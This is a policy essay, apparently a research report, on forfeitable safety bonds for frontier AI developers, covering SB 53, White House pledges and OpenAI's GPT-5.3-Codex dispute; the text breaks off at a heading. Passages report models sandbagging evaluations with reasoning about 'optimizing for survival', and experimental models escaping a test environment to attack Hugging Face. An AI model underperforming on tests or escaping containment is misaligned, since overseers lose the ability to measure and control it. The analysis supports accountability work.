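# Forfeitable Bonds and Bounties for Frontier AI Developers' Safety Claims

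## What is a safety bond, and what would it add to the promises developers make now?

A safety bond is money, or a guarantee of money, that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer posts in advance. The developer loses some or all of it if someone proves that the developer broke a stated safety promise or misreported its safety tests. Part of the lost money can go as a reward to whoever exposed the breach. Other industries have long used bonds. A mining company, for example, may have to put up money that the state can spend on restoring the land if the company abandons the mine. In AI, a bond would secure promises that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, now back with their reputations and the risk of a fairly small fine.

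Many of these promises appear in a *safety framework*, a document in which a developer explains how it will test its models for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks on its own. Developers call the tests *evaluations*. In an evaluation, a developer might ask a model questions about laboratory procedure and compare its answers with those of trained biologists, or place the model in a simulated company network and record how far it breaks in. The developer usually publishes a summary of the results when it releases the model. A *safety claim* can be a commitment about future conduct ("we will run these tests before release") or a statement about the past ("we ran them, and the model stayed below our danger threshold"), and a bond can cover both.

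Suppose that a developer posts $1 billion for two years on five promises:

1. **Testing.** Before it releases any new frontier model, it will run a named list of evaluations for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks.
2. **Reporting.** It will publish the results of those evaluations accurately and completely.
3. **Access.** It will give an outside evaluator at least twenty business days with the model before release.
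4. **Safeguards.** If a model crosses a danger threshold in the safety framework, it will apply the safeguards that the framework prescribes before releasing the model.
5. **Incidents.** It will report any serious safety incident to the state authorities within 72 hours of discovering it.

The developer is invented, but the numbers have precedents in existing rules. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days, and New York and Illinois have both chosen a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

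Suppose that in the ninth month the developer releases a model and reports that it ran the biological-weapons evaluation ten times, with the model under the threshold each time. An employee has logs of fourteen runs, and in the four unreported ones the model went over. The employee files a claim, becoming the *claimant*. An *adjudicator*, who could be an arbitrator, a panel of experts or a court, compares the logs with the published report and decides whether a *trigger* has occurred. A trigger is an event defined in the bond that, if proven, makes the developer lose money. Here it would be a material difference between the recorded and published results. If the adjudicator finds one, the developer loses the amount the bond sets for a false report, perhaps a fifth of the total, or $200 million. Most of that goes to the *beneficiary*, the party entitled to call for payment, which might be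 a state agency or a public fund. The employee gets the rest as a reward. If nobody proves a breach, the developer gets its billion dollars back at the end.

The developer could deposit the billion with a bank or trustee, or it could pay a *surety* to guarantee the sum. A surety is a third party, often an insurance company, that pays the beneficiary if the developer doesn't, and can then recover the money from the developer.

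### Fines, lawsuits and insurance

To fine a developer, a government agency has to learn of a violation, prove it, win its case and collect, and it can collect no more than the statute allows. The developer holds the money until then, and may no longer have it by that time. With a bond, the developer provides the money or a guarantee before anything goes wrong, and agrees at that point on what would trigger forfeiture and how much it would forfeit.

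Liability, the duty to compensate people one has injured, generally requires an injury. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over an incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs can point to an intrusion. The four missing test runs in the example may not have hurt anyone so far, so a court would have little to compensate. The bond would still pay out, because the false report triggers it.

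With insurance, the developer pays a premium and the insurer bears the loss, which may weaken the developer's reason to be careful. With a surety's guarantee, an outside company also pays the claim, but it has a right to recover the money from the developer. The developer therefore bears the loss as long as it can repay the surety.

Similar proposals include AI catastrophe bonds, which would take money from investors after a disaster whether or not anyone had broken a promise, and the economist Robin Hanson's fine-insured bounties, which would pay private enforcers out of fines that the offender's insurer covers.

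### What state law already demands

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the oldest of the three state laws on frontier developers, took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

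A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors and the protection of *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control.

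The legislature left the content of the framework to the developers. A developer must describe how it sets thresholds, but the statute sets no thresholds and lists no tests. The developer may also change its framework, and if the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. So the developer has to comply with whatever its framework currently says, and a developer that writes in general terms has less to violate.

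When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The ban on false statements matters most for these summaries. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, and a large developer also may not make one about its compliance with its own framework. The ban exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless misreport is not protected.

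The maximum penalty for any of these violations is $1 million, with the amount depending on severity. Only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The statute protects certain employees from retaliation but gives no share of the penalty to whoever brought the evidence. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about its risks breaks the law without facing this fine. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The total could be higher, because the maximum applies per violation and the statute has no rule for counting violations. A developer that repeated one false result in five documents might owe for one violation or for five.

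New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California closely, with some additions.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | 72 hours (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | 72 hours (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) |
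| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | Similar to California's |

The New York figure comes from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). That law also requires more detail in the framework than California's does.

The Illinois audit is the most useful of these additions for designing a bond. Each year a large developer will have to hire an auditor who has no financial interest in it and whose pay does not depend on the findings. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and reporting duties, and must explain any material deviation. The developer then has 30 days to make the findings public, in the form of a summary and a version of the report with sensitive details blacked out. The audit covers procedure: whether the developer wrote a framework,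 followed it and published what it had to. An auditor could therefore find a developer fully compliant even if its model is dangerous. But four of the five promises in the example are also about procedure, and the safeguards promise partly is, so an auditor's finding could serve as evidence that a trigger had occurred.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice. It describes the state as trusting companies to design their own risk management, since they hold most of the expertise, while giving public bodies the power to check the companies' claims. It adds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

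### Two rounds of promises to the White House

Federal policy has relied on voluntary commitments. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight of them from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights and report publicly on capabilities and safety. They accepted no penalty for breaking these commitments, and nobody set up a way to monitor compliance.

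In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and scored all 16 companies on every one. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60 per cent, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. Companies did by far the worst on security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

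These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a zero doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Companies had agreed to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and a firm with excellent security might have good reason not to discuss it. Some of the zeros went to companies that largely do not develop models and so had few weights to protect. The exercise does show how hard the commitments were to check. One indicator was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, and Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count as a yes. They recommended that future commitments specify the goal, the evidence that would show completion, and a means of public verification. A bond would need to specify all three before anyone could lose money under it.

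The largest change since the scoring stopped at the end of 2024 has been SB 53, which made publishing a framework, previously voluntary, a legal duty. The federal government has also obtained a second set of promises from the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the first set in 2023.

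*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish. The companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack into systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these groups and see that the company fixes the problems they find.

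Some accounts of the same day, including those by Duball and Londono (2026), call the pact the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is a broadly favourable commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The Joint Commitment is almost certainly the same document as the accord. Duball's account of it lists the same six signatories and four points, and has nearly the same phrase about models that hack technical systems. President Trump also called both "morally binding".

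The pact specifies no consequence for a breach. Duball notes that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Mascellino notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this reference to legislation vague and sees the pact as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters the pact was only "a start".

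The administration's tone then hardened slightly. In October its AI task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House published deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The commitment on the board committee is weaker. Each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the same January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force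 sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### What a bond would change

A bond would need to add little to some of these promises with December dates. "Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026" names an act and a deadline, and an outsider could quickly check whether it was done. A company that misses the deadline today suffers some embarrassment, but with a bond it would also lose money. "Aim to hold a meeting" would not work as a trigger for forfeiture, because a company can fail to hold the meeting and still have aimed to.

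For promises that state law already covers, the most visible difference is the amount of money at stake. The developer in the example has put $1 billion at risk, a thousand times California's maximum fine for one violation. That comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because a single breach would forfeit only part of the bond and a prosecutor might find several violations in one episode. Even so, the developer would forfeit $200 million for one false report, two hundred times what the Attorney General could recover if the report counted as a single violation.

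The bond would also make a commitment harder to drop. SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its framework if it explains the change within 30 days. That flexibility is useful because tests go out of date quickly as models improve, but it also lets a developer under commercial pressure drop an inconvenient commitment and remain in compliance. A developer that had bonded the commitment for two years could still rewrite its framework, but it would owe the money if it failed to do what the bond listed. The drawback is that a named list of evaluations may be half obsolete by the second year. Unless the bond included an agreed way to replace them, the developer would then be paying to run tests that no longer reveal much.

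Under SB 53, an employee with proof of a false report can take it to the Attorney General, who decides whether to sue. A bond could let the employee bring the claim directly and pay a reward if it succeeds. It could also drop the good-faith exception, so that the adjudicator would decide only whether the published results matched the records. That would make claims much easier to decide, but an honest clerical error might cost the developer a large sum, so developers would want either a high bar for what counts as material or very narrow promises.

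A bond would not guarantee safety, because the developer in the example could keep all five promises and still release a model with dangers its evaluations had missed. The $1 billion would also not go far as compensation, since California counts property damage as catastrophic only when it exceeds that sum. If the bond works, it does so by making it expensive to skip a test or hide a result, which requires that outsiders can tell when a developer has done so. Under existing frameworks, they cannot always tell. In early 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required, and OpenAI replied that the framework, properly read, did not require them.

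## Which safety claims are precise enough to stake money on?

The documents that developers publish today contain at least five kinds of safety claim, and a bond could cover some much more easily than others. Checking a web page after a deadline would be enough to prove a breach of some claims, while for others the only evidence is the developer's opinion of its own work.

### Five kinds of claim

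The easiest claims to check are *dated acts*, in which a developer promises to do a named thing by a stated time. For example, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53, OpenAI promises to publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. A bond could cover this promise almost as written, as it could the access promise in the $1 billion example, which has a deadline of twenty business days. The incident promise is slightly harder because its 72 hours start when the developer discovers an incident. The bond would have to define discovery, perhaps as the incident's first entry in the company's log.

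A *process claim* is a claim that the developer ran a named test in a specified way. Developers make many of these in system cards, the reports on testing and safeguards that they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a run of CVE-Bench, a set of 40 exercises in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in web applications. OpenAI states which version of the test it used, that the model had three attempts at each exercise, and that it withheld the applications' source code from the model. It also says it ran only 34 of the 40 exercises because of technical problems. Anyone with the test logs could check each of these statements, so a bond could cover them if someone other than the developer held a copy of the logs.

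Promises about future testing tend to be less precise. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model goes through a "suite" of automated evaluations before release. The framework does not list the tests, so OpenAI could replace a demanding test with an easy one and still keep its promise. The testing promise in the example avoids this problem by naming the evaluations.

A *conditional commitment* says that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will apply certain safeguards. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment calls these "if-then commitments" and calls the capability a "tripwire". The clearest tripwire so far came from xAI, which said in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*,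 xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on such cases, but even xAI's account shows that fixing the test and the number still left room for dispute over which models the rule covered. A bond could cover a conditional commitment if it specified the test, the limit and the models covered in advance.

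The "then" half can also be imprecise. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model with "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that level, and it released the model the same month with stronger safeguards. OpenAI writes the standard that ends the halt, so an adjudicator could check that a standard existed but would have no basis for deciding whether it was high enough.

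Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, has said the original version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. A bond on a conditional commitment would increase that pressure, unless a fixed test score decided whether the condition was met.

*Judgments* are claims that something is good enough. OpenAI concluded in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe cyber harm. The evidence in the same document is mixed. OpenAI paid testers to look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They found six complete ones and 14 partial ones in 1,375 hours. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed its own in about ten hours. OpenAI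 answered that such techniques are hard to find and that its monitoring could still catch the people who used them. Reasonable experts could disagree about whether the safeguards are sufficient, so the conclusion is a poor one to stake $200 million on.

A bond can still cover facts on which a judgment rests, such as the number of jailbreaks that the testers found. Some safeguards also have measurable performance. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An inspector could give the order and time the response. By contrast, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls rigorous safety arguments an "aspirational north star", which is not a commitment that a developer could breach.

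An *honesty claim* says that a developer has not misstated or left out anything material. Developers make this claim implicitly in every system card, and explicitly in the example's reporting promise. A bond can cover it well where records exist to compare with the published text. Sentences that are literally accurate but may give a false impression are much harder to cover. In the introduction to the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". Whether that was true depended on which safeguards counted as "associated", and OpenAI and its critics were arguing about this within days.

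### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests, so OpenAI could not rule it out and applied the rating as a precaution.

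The framework lists what a High cyber rating requires. OpenAI must secure the model against theft and have safeguards against misuse before it offers the model to customers. For "large-scale internal deployment", it must also have safeguards against misalignment. These protect against a model that works against its developer, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. The list makes the misalignment requirement depend only on the rating.

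The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had gone ahead without the misalignment safeguards. This would also have broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 10 February that OpenAI denied the allegation. The company pointed to a note it had already put in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI wrote there that it had always meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

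The framework gives OpenAI's interpretation some support. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears beside the list of safeguards, in the description of the risk that a model might get around OpenAI's monitoring and other controls. A reader who assumes that each safeguard is meant to address the risk beside it could reach the same interpretation. A separate part, on capabilities that OpenAI was still learning to measure, also links long-range autonomy to a report on misalignment safeguards.

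Another passage in the framework counts against OpenAI's reading. It suggests arguments that OpenAI could make in a report on misalignment safeguards, including that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. If the critics are right, OpenAI could still have relied on the model's lack of autonomy, but it would have had to set out the evidence in a formal report for its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews such decisions. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring no report if it believes the model lacks autonomy.

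The difference matters because the evidence on autonomy was weak. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy. It had instead used proxy tests, which measure related abilities, such as TerminalBench, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on these proxies and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. Yet elsewhere in the card OpenAI wrote that the model's results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Improvement doesn't mean that the model had reached long-range autonomy, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no settled threshold for deciding whether it had. The company had been monitoring its own staff's use of Codex models for five months, but it reviewed that activity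 only after the fact and said that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove its point about autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed.

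*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong from April 2025, is a more neutral source because it appeared ten months before anyone had a stake in the answer. Its summary of the new framework lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of a High cyber rating, but qualifies this with "probably". That seems about right, since the critics have the more natural reading but a careful outsider had doubts from the start.

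An adjudicator with $200 million to award would have had to choose between these readings after the event. One more sentence in the framework could have prevented the problem by making the safeguards mandatory for every High model unless OpenAI had published, before deployment, a score below a stated level on a named test of autonomy. OpenAI would then have had to find such a test or apply the safeguards. Even so, the adjudicator could have checked only that safeguards existed, because the framework's examples of safeguards are only illustrations and OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) had described this more general weakness a few months before the dispute.

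### What California has done since

In February the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It does not appear to have acted publicly on the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation since.

The Attorney General has acted against OpenAI over a different matter. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The state opened a formal investigation of the incident and served a subpoena in late September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) mentions the wider AI industry's compliance with California law only as something the department continues to monitor. The state sued in mid-November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint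 for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

The two matters overlap in substance. After the Hugging Face incident, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for internal deployment. The state's lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about its monitoring and secure test environments. But the state sued after an attack on a real company. The February allegation concerned a missing safeguard with no known victim, which is the situation a bond is supposed to cover.

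In September, the Midas Project further alleged that OpenAI had not published "risk tiers" for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Frontier Governance Framework sets out tiers from one to three for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but none for its fourth category, harmful manipulation. OpenAI again said that it was confident of its compliance. Under the framework, the company estimates risks using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it never clearly promises to publish a tier for every model, so it has plenty of room to argue that it complied. A bond could cover the tiers only if it removed that qualification and set a date for publication.

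OpenAI said in February that it would make the disputed wording of the Preparedness Framework more explicit in future versions. By August it was rewriting the document because Astra was approaching the Critical threshold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### How an evaluation can mislead

Even a precisely worded claim about an evaluation can mislead outsiders about what a model can do, for example if the developer reports results selectively. In the running example, the developer publishes ten test runs and leaves out the four in which the model crossed the danger threshold. Published documents rarely reveal such omissions, but the CVE-Bench result shows how much one could change a score. GPT-5.3-Codex solved about 90 per cent of the 34 exercises that OpenAI ran. Its score on the full set of 40 would have been about 77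 per cent if it had failed the other six, and about 92 per cent if it had solved them. A developer that wanted its model to look harmless could drop the exercises the model was best at. In this case, OpenAI disclosed the gap and rated the model High anyway, so the missing exercises did not affect the rating.

An evaluation also misleads if the testers put too little effort into *elicitation*, which means drawing out what the model can do. The Carnegie Endowment's primer warns that a model that appears to lack a dangerous capability may show it with different prompts, further training or better tools. In one of several examples in OpenAI's card, the older model GPT-5.2-Thinking seemed to do worse than related models on questions about laboratory work relevant to biological weapons, but only because it had declined to answer 30 per cent of them fully. OpenAI counts such refusals as successes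 when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that it does not mistake caution for inability.

The software a model runs in also affects its test results. When the security company Irregular tested models on simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 86 per cent of the time and the older GPT-5.2-Thinking succeeded every time. On OpenAI's own simulated networks, the newer model was well ahead, solving 12 of 15 scenarios, while the older one solved 7 of the 11 for which OpenAI published a result. Irregular had run the older model in its own agent software and the newer one in OpenAI's. The exercises also differed, so the software may explain only part of the reversal, but a developer that could choose the setup could influence which model looked more dangerous. The length of a test matters too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex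 was still producing new results after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks, and a one-hour test would have missed those results.

Sometimes the developer tests a different version from the one it releases. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and was covered by that model's evaluations. The spokesperson later said that Google had also run additional safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher plausibly infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along,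 though only Google knows whether it was.

OpenAI was more open about a similar gap. Testers looked for jailbreaks in its cyber safeguards on GPT-5.2-Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex, not on the model it later released. OpenAI stated this in the card and judged that a newer model would probably not change the results significantly. A bond could require that kind of disclosure. It could not simply require every test to use the released version, because good elicitation sometimes needs a special variant. The Preparedness Framework, for instance, calls for capability tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses.

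Finally, a model may behave differently because it is being tested. It may underperform on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions about biology and chemistry, even when nothing in its instructions gave it a reason to. In some cases the model's written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A developer can accurately report a sandbagged score and still understate the danger. The Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to find a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a conservative upper bound. It would be unfair to take a developer's money for sandbagging it failed to detect, but a bond could require the developer to publish any evidence of sandbagging that it or its outside evaluators found.

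### Error, negligence and misrepresentation

Suppose again that the developer reports ten runs when there were fourteen. The published report alone would not show whether this was an honest error, negligence or misrepresentation. It was an honest error if a software fault dropped four runs and a sensible system of checks missed it, negligence if nobody compared the report with the logs, and misrepresentation if someone knew about the four runs and left them out.

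Small honest errors are common in documents of this length. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, the results table lists GPT-5.2-Codex as having solved the Leaked Token scenario, but the text below it names GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The overall pass rates agree with the table, so the error is almost certainly a slip in the text. It concerns older models and has no bearing on the new model's safety, yet a bond that penalized every inaccuracy would have cost OpenAI a large sum for it.

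Negligence and misrepresentation are harder to tell apart, because the difference depends on what people at the company knew. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. Assurances of constant oversight during that period look like misrepresentation if staff ignored the signs, but if staff missed them, the fault may have been poor monitoring. A court will probably need internal messages and testimony to decide which happened, and these take a long time to obtain.

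A bond can avoid most of this inquiry by tying the basic forfeiture to any discrepancy between the report and the records, whatever its cause. It would be fairer with a short correction period, to protect a developer that finds its own mistake, and a larger forfeiture if the developer is proven to have known of the discrepancy, to keep the heaviest loss for deceit. A claimant who could prove only the discrepancy would still win something. Keeping SB 53's good-faith exception would be gentler on developers, but it would bring back the argument about how careful they had been.

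### From a vague promise to a trigger

A developer might write in its framework, "We rigorously test our models for biological risks and are transparent about the results." Nobody could prove a breach of this promise, because it does not identify the models or the tests, sets no deadline, and uses words that are matters of judgment ("rigorously" and "transparent"). The developer could replace it with the following terms for the reporting promise in the $1 billion bond.

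| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Object | The developer will publish the results of every evaluation in Schedule A for each model that it trains with more than 10^26 operations and offers to anyone outside the company. Schedule A gives the version of each evaluation, the tools and time the model gets, the minimum number of runs and the score that crosses the danger threshold. |
| Date | The developer will publish the report no later than the moment of release. The report will cover every run that the developer started on the model before then, and will identify the version it used in each. |
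| Evidence | The test software will send a record of each run, at its start and at its end, to a log held by an outside trustee. A claimant can prove a breach by showing that the report differs from the log, or that the developer ran a listed evaluation without logging it. |
| Materiality | A difference is material if the report omits a run that crossed the threshold, puts a score on the wrong side of the threshold, understates the number of runs by more than 5 per cent or misidentifies the version tested. |
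| Exceptions | The developer forfeits nothing if it corrects the report within ten business days of release and before anyone files a claim. It may exclude a run from its averages if the report lists the run, its score and a technical reason. It may withhold details that would help an attacker if it gives them to the adjudicator. |

The figures are illustrative, and experts would need to set them for each evaluation in a real bond. The log is the most demanding part, since it would add some work to every test. A determined developer could still hide an evaluation by running it on a separate system, so an employee's own records would count as evidence alongside the trustee's log.

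Under these terms, the claim over the fourteen runs is fairly simple. The developer reported only ten of the fourteen runs in the records, understating the number by 29 per cent, and omitted four results above the threshold. Either difference would be enough. The adjudicator would not have to decide whether the model was dangerous or whether anyone had meant to hide anything.

The developer might argue that the four runs were invalid because someone had given the model the wrong tools. That could well be true, since test environments often have faults, but the exception required the developer to list those runs in the report with their scores and the reason for excluding them. Had it done so, it would have kept its $200 million, and outside experts could have judged whether the reason was good.

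## How much money would have to be at stake to change a developer's behaviour?

In the running example, the developer loses $200 million if the employee proves that its report left out four of its fourteen test runs. Whether the risk of that loss would have made the developer report all fourteen depends on how much it gained by hiding the four and how likely it thought anyone was to prove the omission.

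### The basic condition

Call the gain from breaking a promise G, the probability that someone proves the breach p, and the money forfeited for it B. A developer that keeps its promise gains nothing extra and gets its money back. A developer that breaks it gains G and loses B with probability p, so on average it comes out ahead by G − pB. Breaking the promise stops paying once that figure falls to zero, which happens when

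B ≥ G / p.

Suppose hiding the four runs lets the developer release its model on schedule, which is worth $400 million, and the chance of proof is 0.25. The forfeiture then has to be at least $1.6 billion. If the chance of proof rises to 0.4, $1 billion is enough, which is the full bond in the example. The table shows the forfeiture needed for other gains and probabilities.

| Chance of proof | Gain of $100 million | Gain of $400 million | Gain of $1 billion |
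|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1 billion | $4 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.25 | $400 million | $1.6 billion | $4 billion |
| 0.4 | $250 million | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 0.8 | $125 million | $500 million | $1.25 billion |

B is the amount the developer loses for a particular breach, which may be much less than the total bond. At a 0.4 chance of proof, a $200 million forfeiture costs the developer $80 million on average, so it deters only false reports worth up to $80 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million has an expected cost of $250,000 if the chance of proof is 0.25 and $400,000 if it is 0.4. Even the larger figure is only a thousandth of the $400 million gain. If proof were certain, the Attorney General would still have to establish 400 separate violations to cancel out that gain.

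The formula assumes that the developer cares only about the average financial result and keeps its gain even if it loses the case. If the developer also lost the gain when the breach was proved, for instance because it had to withdraw the model, the forfeiture would need to be only G(1 − p)/p, or $1.2 billion instead of $1.6 billion in the first case. Damage to the developer's reputation would lower the required sum further. However, executives act on their own estimate of p, and people about to hide something probably tend to think they will get away with it, which would raise the required sum.

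Proof takes several steps, and p is the product of their probabilities. Suppose that someone willing to consider making a claim has evidence in half of all cases, comes forward in five out of eight of those cases, and then wins four times out of five. Then p is 0.5 × 0.625 × 0.8, or 0.25. Persuading everyone who has evidence to come forward, perhaps with a reward, would raise p to 0.4.

*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) derives the same condition for a worker who posts a bond with an employer and may then shirk. Since a larger bond can make up for any fall in p, the condition oddly implies that an employer could save money by hardly monitoring anyone and demanding enormous bonds. In the developer's case, a 1 per cent chance of proof would require a $40 billion bond.

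Dickens and colleagues cite a survey from the 1980s that put American businesses' spending on security at about $12 billion a year, but employers rarely required workers to pay bonds up front. Workers may lack the cash, and an employer that holds a bond has a reason to find a pretext for keeping it. Dickens and colleagues gave most weight to two other explanations, that courts refuse to enforce penalties far above the damage done and that harsh penalties offend honest workers. Frontier developers have more cash than workers do, but the other problems still apply. It is probably easier to raise the chance of proving that a safety claim was false than to keep raising the bond.

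### How large is the gain?

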